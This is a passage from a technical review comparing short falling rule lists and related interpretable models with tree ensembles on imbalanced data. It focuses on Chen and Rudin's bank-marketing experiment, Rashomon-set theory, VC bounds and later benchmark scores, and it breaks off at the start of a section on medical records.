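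The three pruning facts are theorems, but the search that uses them is random and does not cover every list, so its answer is not proven optimal. Another run at w = 7 returned a seven-rule list with a loss of 0.566, which is longer and worse than the six-rule list. Chen and Rudin think an exhaustive search may be feasible because the falling constraint rules out so many lists, but they did not run one.

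### Bayesian rule lists

Bayesian methods instead assign each possible list a probability given the data, with a prior that typically favours short lists, and then explore the lists by making random changes to a current one. Letham and colleagues published a method of this kind for ordinary rule lists in 2015, and Yang and colleagues later made it faster. Wang and Rudin's original falling rule lists are also Bayesian. Users can also average the predictions of many lists using these probabilities, but the result is no longer one short list that a person can read.

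None of these methods takes w as an input. The user applies the threshold 1/(1 + w) to the finished list.

Chen and Rudin compared their search with Wang and Rudin's Bayesian method on the full bank data at w = 1, 3, 5 and 7. They ran 3,000 rounds of their search and 6,000 steps of the Bayesian one and plotted weighted training loss against running time. Their search tended to reach a lower loss sooner, although the Bayesian method ended with a slightly lower loss in one of the repeated runs. The timings exclude antecedent mining. The comparison also favours their search, as they acknowledge, because the Bayesian method does not try to minimise weighted loss.

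The final Bayesian and optimized lists were more similar than the emphasis on speed suggests. In one of the two pairs Chen and Rudin print, the first four rules are identical and both lists have a loss of 0.569 at w = 7. In the other, the Bayesian list has a loss of 0.575 and the optimized list 0.566.

The Bayesian list in the first pair also has three more rules, with shares from 0.12 down to 0.08, and an "else" of 0.04. These rules change no decision at w = 7, so the optimized list leaves them out. At w = 15, however, the bank can use the Bayesian list to skip 12,502 clients, for a loss of 0.785. With the six-rule list fitted for w = 7, it would have to phone everybody, for a loss of 0.883. Fitting a list to one value of w removes detail that a user with another value would need.

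### Softly falling lists

The falling constraint can be too strict. Chen and Rudin give an example with 14 positive and 5 negative cases and an antecedent that catches 8 positives and 3 negatives. The share of positives is 8/11 (0.727) among the cases it catches and 6/8 (0.75) among the rest. Because the share rises, the antecedent cannot open a falling list. If every candidate catches the same numbers of positives and negatives, the only falling list is the trivial one, a single "else" with a share of 14/19. Yet a gap of 0.023 between groups of 11 and 8 cases could easily be chance.

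The remedy is the softly falling list, which replaces the constraint with a penalty. For each rule whose share exceeds the lowest share above it, the objective rises by C₁ times the excess. After the search, the algorithm lowers each such rule's probability to the lowest share above it, so the probabilities the user sees never increase down the list. In the toy case, the penalty at C₁ = 0.5 is 0.011, and the "else" would show 0.727 instead of 0.75.

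The softer version now allows the one-rule list, but its objective still favors the trivial list. At any w of 1 or more, the threshold is at most 0.5, so both lists label all 19 cases positive and have the same weighted loss. The one-rule list therefore scores worse by C plus the penalty. An extra rule has to change some decisions before the objective can favor it.

A small C₁ can also make the list show misleading probabilities. At w = 7 and C₁ = 0.05, Chen and Rudin's algorithm returned a list in which rule 2 covers people with housing loans and shows a 7% chance of subscribing. A later rule covers 10,888 clients, of whom 18% subscribed, but the list shows 7% for them too. The search scored the later rule by its true share, which is above the threshold of 0.125. The displayed 7% is below the threshold, so the bank would not phone these clients. Showing 7% instead of 18% raises the weighted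 loss from 0.579 to 0.679.

At C₁ = 0.5, the value Chen and Rudin used in their comparisons, the printed softly falling list for w = 7 needed no adjustment. Its loss was 0.586, higher than the 0.560 of the strictly falling list. Every strictly falling list is also a softly falling list with no penalty, so the best soft list should be at least as good. The search did not find it among the larger set of lists that the soft version allows.

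### Proving that a list is optimal

CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) finds a list that is provably optimal, but for a different objective. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) minimises the share of training cases the list misclassifies plus a penalty λ for each rule. Each rule predicts the majority class of the cases it catches, and the share of positive cases need not fall from one rule to the next.

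CORELS uses branch and bound, extending prefixes one rule at a time. Because a longer list keeps all the mistakes its prefix has made, the errors so far plus λ per rule are a lower bound on the objective of every extension. The algorithm drops a prefix once this bound reaches the best objective found. It also keeps only the best order of each set of antecedents, which Angelino and colleagues found essential for problems of realistic size. When no prefixes are left, the best list is provably optimal on the training data. On data sets with thousands of cases and hundreds of rules, CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

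Under another of its theorems, each rule in an optimal list must catch at least a share λ of all cases and classify at least that many correctly. The proof deletes a rule and counts the errors this adds. Chen and Rudin note that this kind of support bound cannot hold for falling lists. Deleting a rule sends its cases further down the list, where they can raise a later share of positives above an earlier one, so the shortened list may no longer be allowed.

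The theorem also shows why plain accuracy is a poor objective when one class is rare. Angelino and colleagues predicted whether New York police would find a weapon on a person they had stopped, using 325,800 records with 10,885 weapons. At λ = 0.01, a rule that outputs "weapon" has to classify at least 3,258 cases correctly, which is about 30% of all the weapons. It also has to be right more than half the time, although only 3.3% of the records include a weapon. The likely result is a list that always outputs "no weapon".

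Angelino and colleagues avoided this by resampling the training data but not the test data. The enlarged training sets have almost exactly twice as many cases as there were negatives, which implies equal numbers of the two classes. Minimising plain errors on such data is roughly the same as minimising weighted loss with w = 29, the number of negatives per positive. CORELS can therefore produce a cost-sensitive list, but here the weight came from the class ratio rather than a judgement of how serious it is to miss a weapon. Angelino and colleagues say that class weights could be built into CORELS, but they do not do this.

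### Constraints, other objectives and large data

Rudin and Ertekin choose a rule list by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and all the formulas are linear. One set of variables gives each rule's position in the list, and another records which rule decides each case. The program maximises the number of correct predictions, minus a penalty for each rule and each condition. General-purpose software can solve it and prove that the solution is optimal.

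This approach makes it easy to add requirements. Rudin and Ertekin say that ordinary tree algorithms cannot ensure, for example, a false positive rate of at most 20%. In Rudin and Ertekin's program, the number of false positives is a sum of the variables that record which rule decides each negative case, so a cap on it is one more linear constraint. A weight w can be added just as easily by multiplying the terms for positive cases. A hospital that can follow up only a limited number of false alarms may find a cap easier to specify than a cost ratio.

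The drawback is speed. Rudin and Ertekin say their method cannot handle huge data sets, and Angelino and colleagues say general-purpose solvers cannot compete with CORELS.

Lin and colleagues published Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT) in 2020 with imbalanced data in mind. A user can choose an objective such as the F-score or the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy, and GOSDT finds a sparse tree that is provably optimal for that objective on the training data. Like any tree, though, the result does not gather the high-risk cases at the top.

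For large data sets, Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, propose SamRuLe, which runs an exact algorithm such as CORELS on a random sample. They prove how large the sample must be for the returned list to have, with a probability the user sets, a loss on the full data of at most ℓ + ε × max(ℓ, θ). Here ℓ is the loss of the best list on the full data, and ε and θ are tolerances. The sample size depends on these tolerances, the length of the list and the number of features, but not on the number of cases in the full data. For lists of up to four one-test rules over 152 features, with ε = 0.5, θ = 0.05 and a 95% probability, the formula gives about 16,000 cases.

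In Pellegrina and Vandin's tests, SamRuLe was up to 100 times faster than CORELS, and its lists were much closer to optimal than the theorem guarantees. Six of the eight data sets were small ones whose rows they had copied 100 or 200 times, so the speed-up on the original data would be smaller.

The guarantee is weak when positives are rare, because the loss is again plain error. On Chen and Rudin's bank data, always answering "no" has a loss of 0.117, and the best list they found at w = 1 has a loss of 0.107. Pellegrina and Vandin used ε from 0.25 to 1. Even at 0.25, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.134, so a list that finds no subscribers would satisfy it. An ε below about 0.09 would rule out that list, but for lists of the size above, the formula then gives a sample size of more than 170,000 cases, nearly four times the number of clients in the bank data.

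## What theory says about the gap between a short list and an ensemble

CORELS can prove that no other rule list beats the one it returns, but a forest may still do much better on the same data. In theory, this gap could be small on noisy data, because many different models often do about equally well there and some of them are likely to be simple. It could be large when the data contain patterns that an ensemble represents easily but a short list can't represent.

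### Many good models

Breiman noticed that quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) used this effect to argue that accurate simple models often exist. Their Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose training loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models of that kind that belong to the set.

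In the simplest version of the argument, the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models and 1% of them are good. With a sample of 526, there is a 99% probability that the best simple model's training loss is close to the best complex model's true loss. If only 0.1% are good, the required sample rises to 5,156. The authors admit that nobody picks a class of simple models at random.

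Their more realistic theorem has three premises:

1. Every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it.
2. Models that are close together have similar losses. If two models are δ apart, their losses differ by at most Kδ, for some constant K.
3. The Rashomon set is large enough to hold several non-overlapping balls, each made up of all models within δ of a central one.

Each ball then contains at least one simple model, so there are at least as many good simple models as there are balls.

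The conclusion is proved from the premises, but the premises may not hold for a given data set. Under the first premise, the best complex model has a simple neighbour within δ, and that neighbour's loss is at most Kδ higher, even if there are hardly any other good models. A large Rashomon set helps when Kδ is too big to be reassuring, and it gives the user more simple models to choose from.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that sparse trees approximate deeper ones, and that any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single, deeper tree. But that equivalent tree may be enormous, and there is no guarantee that a tree with seven leaves or a list of six rules approximates it well.

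### What the experiments add

Semenova, Rudin and Parr looked for the pattern in 38 classification data sets. They trained logistic regression, single trees, forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on each. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth 7 per fold and counting those whose error was within 5 percentage points of the best. Wherever the ratio was large, the five methods' accuracies were within about 5 points of one another, but the methods sometimes also agreed when the ratio was small.

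"Large" here means about 10⁻³⁷ percent. A random sample of simple models would need about 10³⁹ members to include a good one, so the random-sample theorem cannot explain why simple models did well here; they did well because the algorithms searched for good ones.

Rudin and colleagues give a more concrete case, using credit records from the scoring company FICO. Accuracy in predicting loan default was 69.7% for a forest, 72.3% for boosted trees, and about 72% for a single tree with seven leaves. They conclude that many fields have no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But they describe the FICO data as balanced, so this case is weak evidence about rare classes.

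### Why noise might help

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue in four steps that many data sets have large Rashomon ratios because their outcomes are noisy. For example, two patients with identical records may fare differently.

**Label noise makes a model's measured loss more variable.** They prove this for plain error. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and random noise flips 20% of the labels, its error rises to 26%, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

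A proven upper limit on the gap between training and true error rises with the variance, but the gap itself need not rise.

**The analyst notices and chooses a simpler kind of model.** This is a claim about people's behaviour. To illustrate it, the researchers added label noise to four data sets and chose tree depth by cross-validation. The best depth fell as the noise grew.

Simpler kinds of model have larger Rashomon ratios. This has been proved for fully grown trees of increasing depth, under assumptions about the leaves and features, and observed on 19 data sets.

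They acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets better than theory does. The third step also has a gap. The experiments show that noise favours shallower trees over deeper ones, and boosted ensembles with fewer trees over those with more, but they do not show that a single shallow tree performs as well as an ensemble. An ensemble has its own protection against noise because it averages many trees.

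### What rare positives do to the argument

These studies mostly measure plain error, which inflates the Rashomon set with useless models when positives are rare. In the bank data, always answering "no" has an error only 0.01 higher than the best list Chen and Rudin found at w = 1, so a tolerance of 0.05 admits that model and almost any other that rarely predicts "yes". At w = 7 the weighted losses differ by 0.26, so the same tolerance excludes the model that always answers "no". The definition of a Rashomon set allows any loss, so a user can choose the weighted one, but the theorems about noise would need new proofs.

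Weighting positives by w also means that a list must agree with a forest more closely to guarantee a similar loss. If the two models disagree on 1% of cases, their unweighted error rates differ by at most 0.01. If those cases are all positives, the models' weighted losses can differ by up to 0.01w. On the bank data at w = 7, that is 0.07, an eighth of the list's loss.

### What a short list cannot express

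The opposing argument concerns problems with little noise. Rudin and colleagues concede that the Rashomon set can be tiny when a complicated function determines the labels exactly. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) repeats the caveat that the Rashomon effect may be weaker without noise.

Rivest showed that a list with k tests per rule can represent every tree of depth k, but the list may need a great many rules. For example, Rivest's construction uses 2ᵏ⁻¹ rules to represent whether an odd number of k features are present, which is 32 rules for six features. In *Research Note on Decision Lists*, Kohavi and Benson (1993) gave a counterexample to a step in one of Rivest's proofs and proved a stronger theorem that implies Rivest's.

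Votes are even harder for a short rule list to represent. Suppose there are five independent yes/no features, each present in 20% of cases, and a case is positive if at least three are present, which makes 5.8% of cases positive. An ensemble of five one-split trees, one per feature, with equal votes, classifies every case correctly.

No list with at most two tests per rule can do this, however long it is. The first rule that catches any cases fixes at most two features. The other three can still make a case positive or negative, so the rule's output is wrong for some of the cases it catches. Even if two features are present, the case is positive only if at least one of the other three is also present, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%.

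A rule list with three tests per rule can exactly reproduce a majority vote of five features by using one rule for each set of three features. That takes ten rules, the minimum for a list whose rules all output "yes". For a majority vote of eleven features, the same kind of list needs 462 rules with six tests each.

### How much the list loses

An imperfect list may still be good enough. This falling list has two tests per rule:

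1. If features 1 and 2 are present, the probability is 48.8%.
2. Else if 3 and 4 are present, 46.7%.
3. Else if 3 and 5 are present, 33.3%.
4. Else if 4 and 5 are present, 33.3%.
5. Else 0%.

If the user acts on all four rules, the list finds every positive, but 59% of its alarms are false. It misses no positives because any three features include either both 1 and 2 or at least two of 3, 4 and 5.

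A list that can also output "no" before the end does better:

1. If 1 and 2 are present, yes.
2. Else if 3 and 4 are present, yes.
3. Else if 5 is absent, no.
4. Else if 1 and 2 are absent, no.
5. Else if 3 and 4 are absent, no.
6. Else yes.

Only the first two rules make mistakes, and this list raises half as many false alarms as the falling one because an optimal falling list cannot use early "no" rules. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) call falling rule lists a highly restricted class, and their algorithm instead returns all near-optimal falling trees.

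In the last column of the table, which adds noise, 30% of cases with three or more features present are positive, as are 5% of all other cases. At w = 9 the threshold is 0.1, so the best possible classifier still predicts positive for exactly the cases with three or more features.

| Classifier | Loss at w = 1, no noise | Loss at w = 9, no noise | Loss at w = 9, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal votes | 0 | 0 | 0.464 |
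| List with early "no" rules | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.485 |
| Falling list, acting on all four rules | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.505 |
| Always "no" | 0.058 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

At w = 1, no falling list with two tests per rule beats always answering "no", because its first rule is right at most 48.8% of the time. At w = 9, both lists are far better than always answering "no" but still worse than the vote.

Noise halves the gap in loss between the falling list and the vote, from 0.082 to 0.041, as expected from the Rashomon argument. But it reduces the vote's improvement over always answering "no" even more, from 0.521 to 0.116. The list achieves 84% of that improvement without noise and 65% with it. On a noisy problem, a small gap in loss can therefore be a large part of the possible improvement.

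These figures favor the vote because they assume it is already known. A real ensemble would have to learn it from the data, and noise makes that harder.

### Coarse ranking

A list of m rules gives at most m + 1 distinct scores. This may not matter when the user acts on everyone above a fixed threshold, but it matters more when capacity is limited. If the bank can make only 500 calls, its list gives 1,509 clients the same probability of 0.65, so the bank cannot use the list to choose among them. A forest's finer ranking helps here only if the features still carry information about the outcome within that group.

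The bank's list leaves 35% of pairs tied in its final "else". If an ensemble ranked the subscriber higher in 70% of those pairs, this alone would raise the AUROC by 0.07.

Coarse scores do not always matter, though. The falling list for the five features has only four distinct scores, but its AUROC is 0.963, compared with 1 for the vote. Its weakness is false alarms, which lower AUROC only slightly because there are so many negatives.

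### Few positives per rule

A rule's probability estimate is uncertain when the rule covers few training cases. If a rule covers 100 cases and 20 are positive, the estimate is 20%, but a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from 13% to 29%. Acting on the rule is worthwhile when w is above 4 if the true share is 20%, above about 2.5 if it is 29%, and above about 6.5 if it is 13%.

When positives are rare, the relative uncertainty of a rule's estimate depends far more on the number of positives than on the number of cases. A rule with 20 positives among 1,000 cases has an estimate of 2% and an interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. Relative to the estimate, that interval is slightly wider than the one for 20 positives among 100 cases. Halving the relative uncertainty takes about 80 positives. Liu's most imbalanced data set has 34 positives, so a list for it could have only one rule with 20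 or more.

The bank's data set is much larger, but its list has the same problem near the threshold. The share of subscribers in its sixth rule is barely above the 12.5% threshold at w = 7, and the interval runs from 11% to 16%, so it is unclear whether the bank should phone these clients. The interval is also too optimistic, because the algorithm picked this rule from many candidates partly for its high share, which is probably due in part to luck.

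The leaves of a forest's trees are usually even smaller, often with a single case each. But a forest averages hundreds of trees grown on different samples, so a leaf whose estimate is off by chance has little effect. A short list gives each case one rule's estimate, so that rule's error is not averaged out.

### Why short lists overfit less

In return, the list has few ways to fit chance patterns. One measure of this capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way. The lower it is, the closer a model's training error tends to be to its error on new cases.

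Pellegrina and Vandin prove that lists of up to k rules, with up to z tests each over d yes/no features, have a VC dimension of at most kz log₂(2ed/z) + 2, where e ≈ 2.718. This bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules and the number of tests per rule, but only slowly with the number of features. Their version of the bank data has 152 features, so lists of up to six two-test rules have a VC dimension of at most 106. Doubling the number of features would raise the bound by 12.

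They also prove lower limits that are fairly close to the upper ones. For lists of up to four one-test rules over the same 152 features, the VC dimension is between 21 and 34. An earlier result put the VC dimension of lists of any length at the number of candidate rules, which would be 276 for Chen and Rudin's bank experiment. Most of the protection against overfitting therefore comes from keeping the list short.

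A fully grown tree can fit any labels given to distinct cases, so its VC dimension is limited only by how many different cases can exist. Forests of such trees still usually predict well on new data because averaging removes much of the trees' error, an effect the VC dimension does not capture. The theory gives a reason to trust a short list's training error, but it does not show that an ensemble's true error will be higher than the list's.

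Pellegrina and Vandin turn the VC limit into a guarantee that holds for all lists of a given size at once. Let ℓ be a list's training error on m cases and ω = kz ln(2ed/z) + 2. With probability 1 − δ, the true error is at most

ℓ + √(2ℓ(ω + ln(2/δ))/m) + 2(ω + ln(2/δ))/m.

For a list of up to six two-test rules with a training error of 0.107 on the bank's 45,211 clients, the true error is at most 0.130 with 95% probability. Always answering "no" has an error of 0.117, so even with this many clients the bound does not guarantee that the list does better.

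Rare positives weaken the guarantee further, because only positives help estimate the share of positives that a list misses. The bank's list for w = 7 misses 44.7% of subscribers in training. Applying the same formula to the 5,289 subscribers alone gives a limit of 59%. With 500 subscribers, the limit would be above 100% and guarantee nothing.

The limits are this loose because they must hold for the worst list a search could return. Testing one finished list on new cases gives a much tighter estimate. With 500 new subscribers, the bank could estimate the list's miss rate to within about 4 percentage points.

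## The bank-marketing experiment

Chen and Rudin ran the most direct test of short rule lists against tree ensembles on an imbalanced task, using the bank's data. Their falling rule lists did about as well as a random forest and boosted trees. But they published the result only as plots, on which a gap large enough to matter to the bank would be hard to see.

### The design

Chen and Rudin used all 45,211 clients and 12 inputs, which they had divided into ranges. The lists could include any of the 276 antecedents that had at most two tests and at least 10% support within one class. They split the clients at random five times, each time training on 80% and testing on 20%. Each test set therefore had about 9,042 clients, including about 1,058 subscribers.

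For each split they took ten positive-class weights, the odd numbers from 1 to 19, and trained a new model for each weight. They compared eight methods:

- strictly falling rule lists and softly falling rule lists, both using the threshold 1/(1 + w);
- single decision trees from three greedy algorithms, CART, C4.5 and C5.0, in versions that take costs into account;
- a random forest and an AdaBoost ensemble, both built from cost-sensitive CART trees;
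- RIPPER, the greedy rule learner that ignores costs.

Each trained model gave one point, made up of its true positive rate and false positive rate on the test clients. RIPPER had a single point, while each of the other methods had ten, which formed its curve across cost settings.

The comparison methods were reasonable for a paper written in 2017, except that they left out gradient boosting, even though XGBoost was already in wide use. The experiment also did not include logistic regression, so it does not show how well a simple weighted sum of the inputs would perform.

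### The result

The curves are close together. Chen and Rudin conclude that their lists are comparable to other widely used classifiers when errors have unequal costs, and call this "possibly surprising" because their models are much more constrained.

Their main paper shows the curves for one split, and the supplement shows the other four and draws the same conclusion. Neither gives the area under any curve, a table of losses or a significance test. Chen's doctoral dissertation, *Interpretability by Design* (2020), shows the curves for one split and repeats the conclusion without adding any of these numbers.

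The printed rule lists allow a partial reconstruction of the plot. Chen and Rudin give client counts for the lists they fitted to the whole data set at four weights, and these counts determine each list's operating point. The points below come from training data, so they are not the plotted points but should be close to them.

| w | Strictly falling: true positive rate | False positive rate | Weighted loss | Softly falling: true positive rate | False positive rate | Weighted loss |
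|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4% | 1.3% | 0.107 | 18.4% | 1.3% | 0.107 |
| 3 | 25.9% | 3.6% | 0.292 | 25.9% | 3.6% | 0.292 |
| 5 | 40.7% | 9.8% | 0.433 | 26.5% | 3.9% | 0.464 |
| 7 | 55.3% | 22.0% | 0.560 | 45.1% | 15.4% | 0.586 |

At w = 5, the softly falling list has a 7% higher loss than the strictly falling one. A ROC plot would not show this difference. The softly falling list's point lies almost exactly on the line joining the strictly falling list's points for w = 3 and w = 5, so the two curves would seem to coincide. The algorithm found a good operating point, but for the wrong w. A ROC curve made by varying w doesn't show which weight produced each point, so it can't reveal this kind of failure, but a table of test losses at each w would.

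### How large a gap could look close

The difference between two models' AUROC values equals the average vertical distance between their ROC curves. If a forest's AUROC were 0.03 higher than a list's, its curve would be higher by an average of 3% of the plot's height, which most readers would consider close on a small plot with seven curves.

A difference of 3 percentage points in true positive rate would matter to the bank. If an ensemble had that advantage over the list at w = 7, with the same false positive rate, it would find 159 more subscribers over the whole data set. At w = 7 they are worth 1,113 wasted calls, and the weighted loss would fall from 0.560 to about 0.536. The bank needs to know the size of this difference to decide whether a readable model is worth it.

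The plots also contain sampling error. With about 1,058 subscribers in a test set, a true positive rate near 55% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same clients is more precise than this suggests, because both are tested on the same easy and hard cases. Using five splits also reduces the error, but by less than five separate data sets would, because the test sets overlap. About two thirds of the clients should appear in at least one test set.

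The ROC curves are also close partly because complete curves share both end points and can differ only in between. At w = 1, all three rules in the printed list require a success in the previous campaign. Only 1,511 clients meet that condition, about 65% of them subscribed, and any competent method will find them. Six of the ten weights, from 9 to 19, put the threshold at or below 0.1. That is below the overall share of subscribers, so a model should select a large part of the client base for calls. One of the Bayesian falling lists that Chen prints would have a loss of 0.834 at w = 19, against 0.883 for phoning everybody. The list therefore gains little over phoning everybody at high weights, and an ensemble may not gain much more.

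### Which inputs the models had

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* page lists 16 inputs for this data set, and Chen and Rudin used 12. They do not name the four they dropped, but the rule lists in the paper and the dissertation together use exactly 12 inputs. The four that do not appear in those lists are the duration of the last call, the day, the month, and the number of days since the bank last contacted the client in an earlier campaign.

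Leaving out call duration was right. The bank learns it only when the call ends, when it also knows the client's answer, and a call that lasts zero seconds always ends in "no". A model that used duration would look much better than any model the bank could use to decide whom to phone.

The experiment still has a milder version of the same problem. The number of contacts in the current campaign includes the last call, so it is final only when the bank stops phoning that client. Before the first call, the bank can't know which clients will end up with a count of one. Rule 5 of the bank's list covers clients with a count of one and no housing loan, so its 14% may be a poor guide to what happens on a first call. This input probably doesn't favour the lists, since all the methods could use it, but it makes every model's scores somewhat unrealistic.

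The other three omissions are harder to justify. The bank knows the month and the time since its last contact before it calls. The lists could have used the extra inputs too, but a list with two tests per rule can use only a few of them, while an ensemble can split on all 16. Dropping inputs may therefore have narrowed the gap between the lists and the ensembles.

Chen and Rudin do not say explicitly whether the ensembles received the original numbers or the ranges, but they describe the data as having 12 discretized predictors, which suggests that every method got the ranges. The ranges in the printed rules are coarse, with age in bands of about a decade (and one band from 60 to 99), earlier contacts grouped as 0, 1 or "2 or more", and one balance range running from 1,000 to 2,000 euros.

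Ranges do not always hurt a forest, though. In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) converted the inputs of a later version of the bank data into yes/no flags, with at most one low and one high cutoff for each numerical input. A forest trained on the flags had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.811 for a forest trained on the original inputs. Their procedure used the outcomes in the training data to choose the cutoffs, unlike fixed ranges such as decades of age, so this result only partly addresses the concern about Chen and Rudin's ranges. XGBoost trained on the original inputs had a higher AUROC than both forests, at 0.821.

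### Whether the ensembles were at their best

Chen and Rudin report no tuning of the ensembles and don't give the number or depth of the trees. On this kind of data, tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran each method in *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 data sets, with default settings and with 200 randomly chosen alternatives, and selected among them by eight-fold cross-validation on the training data. On bank marketing, tuning raised the random forest's score from 0.726 to 0.761.

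That difference of 0.035 is larger than the gap between the tuned forest and the best boosted trees, which score 0.766. A default forest would therefore have been a weak baseline. Chen prints two Bayesian falling lists, with seven and nine rules, that both have an AUROC of 0.726 on their training data, the same as the default forest's score on new data. The match is partly a coincidence, since the inputs differ and training scores overstate the lists' performance. But it shows how a short list could match a default forest and still be clearly behind a tuned one.

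Chen and Rudin's design may have further handicapped the forest. If its trees were fully grown, changing w would hardly have moved its operating point, but they do not report how deep the trees grew.

### How long the lists were

Chen and Rudin barely penalized long rule lists in the comparison. They set the penalty per rule at C = 0.000001, which does little more than break ties.

The experiment compares ensembles with falling lists of whatever length the search produced. Up to w = 7, the strictly falling lists that Chen and Rudin print for this penalty have three to seven rules, which most people would find readable. They print none for higher weights, where the lower threshold allows more rules. For example, all nine rules of the longer Bayesian list have shares above the threshold of 0.05 at w = 19. The lists used for the right-hand side of the curves may therefore have been much longer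 than the one in the paper's opening table.

The supplement does give a way to check what brevity costs at w = 7. Chen and Rudin refitted the list with larger penalties, and the printed counts give the results on training data:

| Penalty per rule (C) | Rules | True positive rate | False positive rate | Weighted loss at w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 6 | 55.3% | 22.0% | 0.560 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 54.1% | 22.1% | 0.571 |
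| 0.1 | 1 | 54.5% | 29.6% | 0.633 |

Phoning nobody has a loss of 0.819. The four-rule list achieves 96% of the six-rule list's improvement on that, and a single rule achieves 72%. The near-zero penalty therefore added little accuracy at this weight, and a bank could use the four-rule list with little increase in loss. Extra complexity helps falling lists little on these data, though an ensemble can use kinds of complexity that a falling list cannot.

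### Later scores on the same data

Recent benchmarks include stronger boosted trees than the 2018 experiment did. None of the three below tested a falling rule list, but all tested other readable models. Zhao and Welsch averaged their scores over 1,000 random 80/20 splits. They removed call duration from a later release of the data, which adds economic indicators such as interest rates. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) used nested cross-validation, which tunes models within each training set, to test two interpretable models of limited size against stronger baselines.

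Among the readable models in the table, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up one learned curve per input. RuleFit and generalized linear rule models (GLRM) add up weighted rules, and FlagGAM adds up weighted flags. All of these models can be inspected, but they are harder to apply by hand than a rule list. LightGBM and CatBoost are gradient-boosting programs similar to XGBoost.

| Model | AUROC in Zhao and Welsch | AUROC in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* | AUROC in Erickson and colleagues, tuned |
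|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.821 | 0.802 | 0.765 |
| LightGBM | – | 0.803 | 0.765 |
| CatBoost | – | – | 0.766 |
| Random forest | 0.811 | – | 0.761 |
| EBM | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.763 |
| GLRM | 0.809 | – | – |
| RuleFit | 0.805 | 0.792 | – |
| FlagGAM | 0.801 | – | – |
| Two size-limited models | – | 0.774 and 0.780 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.784 | – | – |

Scores can be safely compared only within a column. XGBoost's score varies by 0.056 across the three columns, more than the gap between XGBoost and logistic regression in the first column. Erickson and colleagues found that benchmarks often use the same name for versions of a data set that differ in preparation, inputs or even targets, which often makes comparisons across benchmarks invalid. The scores are all low enough to suggest that none of these models had call duration as an input.

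The scores in the first column may also be higher than a model would get in a real campaign. Economic indicators are the same for everyone the bank phones in a given period, so with random splits a model can learn how well each period went and apply that to other clients from the same period. A bank planning its next campaign doesn't have that information.

Within each column, the best boosted trees beat the best interpretable model by 0.012, 0.011 and 0.003. These small gaps support the idea that a black box is unnecessary on this data set. But the interpretable models that come this close are long sums. The size-limited models trail LightGBM by 0.023 and 0.029, and a short falling rule list is probably more restricted.

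The bank's six-rule list has an AUROC of about 0.69 and the two Bayesian lists have 0.726, all on training data. Tuned boosted trees score 0.765 or more on new clients. A gap of 0.04 or more is therefore plausible for a list of this length, although differences in inputs could account for some of it. This is an upper-end guess at the gap that could have gone unnoticed in Chen and Rudin's plots. They refitted their lists for every weight, so the few rules could be used where they mattered for each threshold, which is easier than ranking all the clients with one fixed list.

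Even a real AUROC gap of 0.04 would not be enough to decide which model the bank should use. Most of the gap could come from clients far below the threshold, where the short lists leave tens of thousands of people tied. In that case the ensemble's advantage in weighted loss at w = 7 might be close to zero. If the gap came from clients near the threshold instead, the bank would lose subscribers by using a list. We can't distinguish these cases from AUROC alone, and none of the studies reports weighted losses for both a list and a tuned boosted ensemble.

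### What one data set can show

On the bank's data, as far as the plots can show, the falling rule list did not do much worse than the ensembles. This one example is enough to refute the claim that falling rule lists must always do much worse when classes are imbalanced. It would support the claim that lists generally match ensembles only if it were typical, and in several ways the bank's data look favourable to lists.

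A success in the previous campaign identifies a small group of clients with a very high subscription rate, so this condition fits well at the top of a falling list. The remaining clients are hard for every method to predict, and theoretical arguments about noise suggest that simple models lose the least performance in such conditions.

The data set is also large. Its 5,289 subscribers give most rules in the printed list hundreds of positives each. With only 300 positives and the same 10% support threshold, a rule could rest on 30, and its probability would be far less certain. The imbalance is moderate, at 7.5 negatives per positive. Fraud detection and rare-disease screening can involve hundreds or thousands of negatives per positive, and the bank experiment provides little evidence of how rule lists perform at those ratios.

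## Comparisons on medical records

In the bank's data, success in the previous campaign was such a strong signal that a rule list could get much of its predictive power from the first rule. Medical records can contain similar signals, since a patient who has had one stroke is much more likely than others to have another. Doctors have also long used risk scores short enough to calculate by hand, so in medicine a rule list has to compete with those as well as with ensembles. Two studies from 2015 compared rule lists with random forests at predicting a fairly rare outcome in patients, and newer work has tested other kinds of readable rules.

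### Stroke after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Doctors can estimate the risk with CHADS2, a points score with five inputs. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) tried to improve on CHADS2 with a Bayesian rule list in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*. They used records from Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and kept all 12,586 patients with a year of records both before and after diagnosis. Of these, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of diagnosis.

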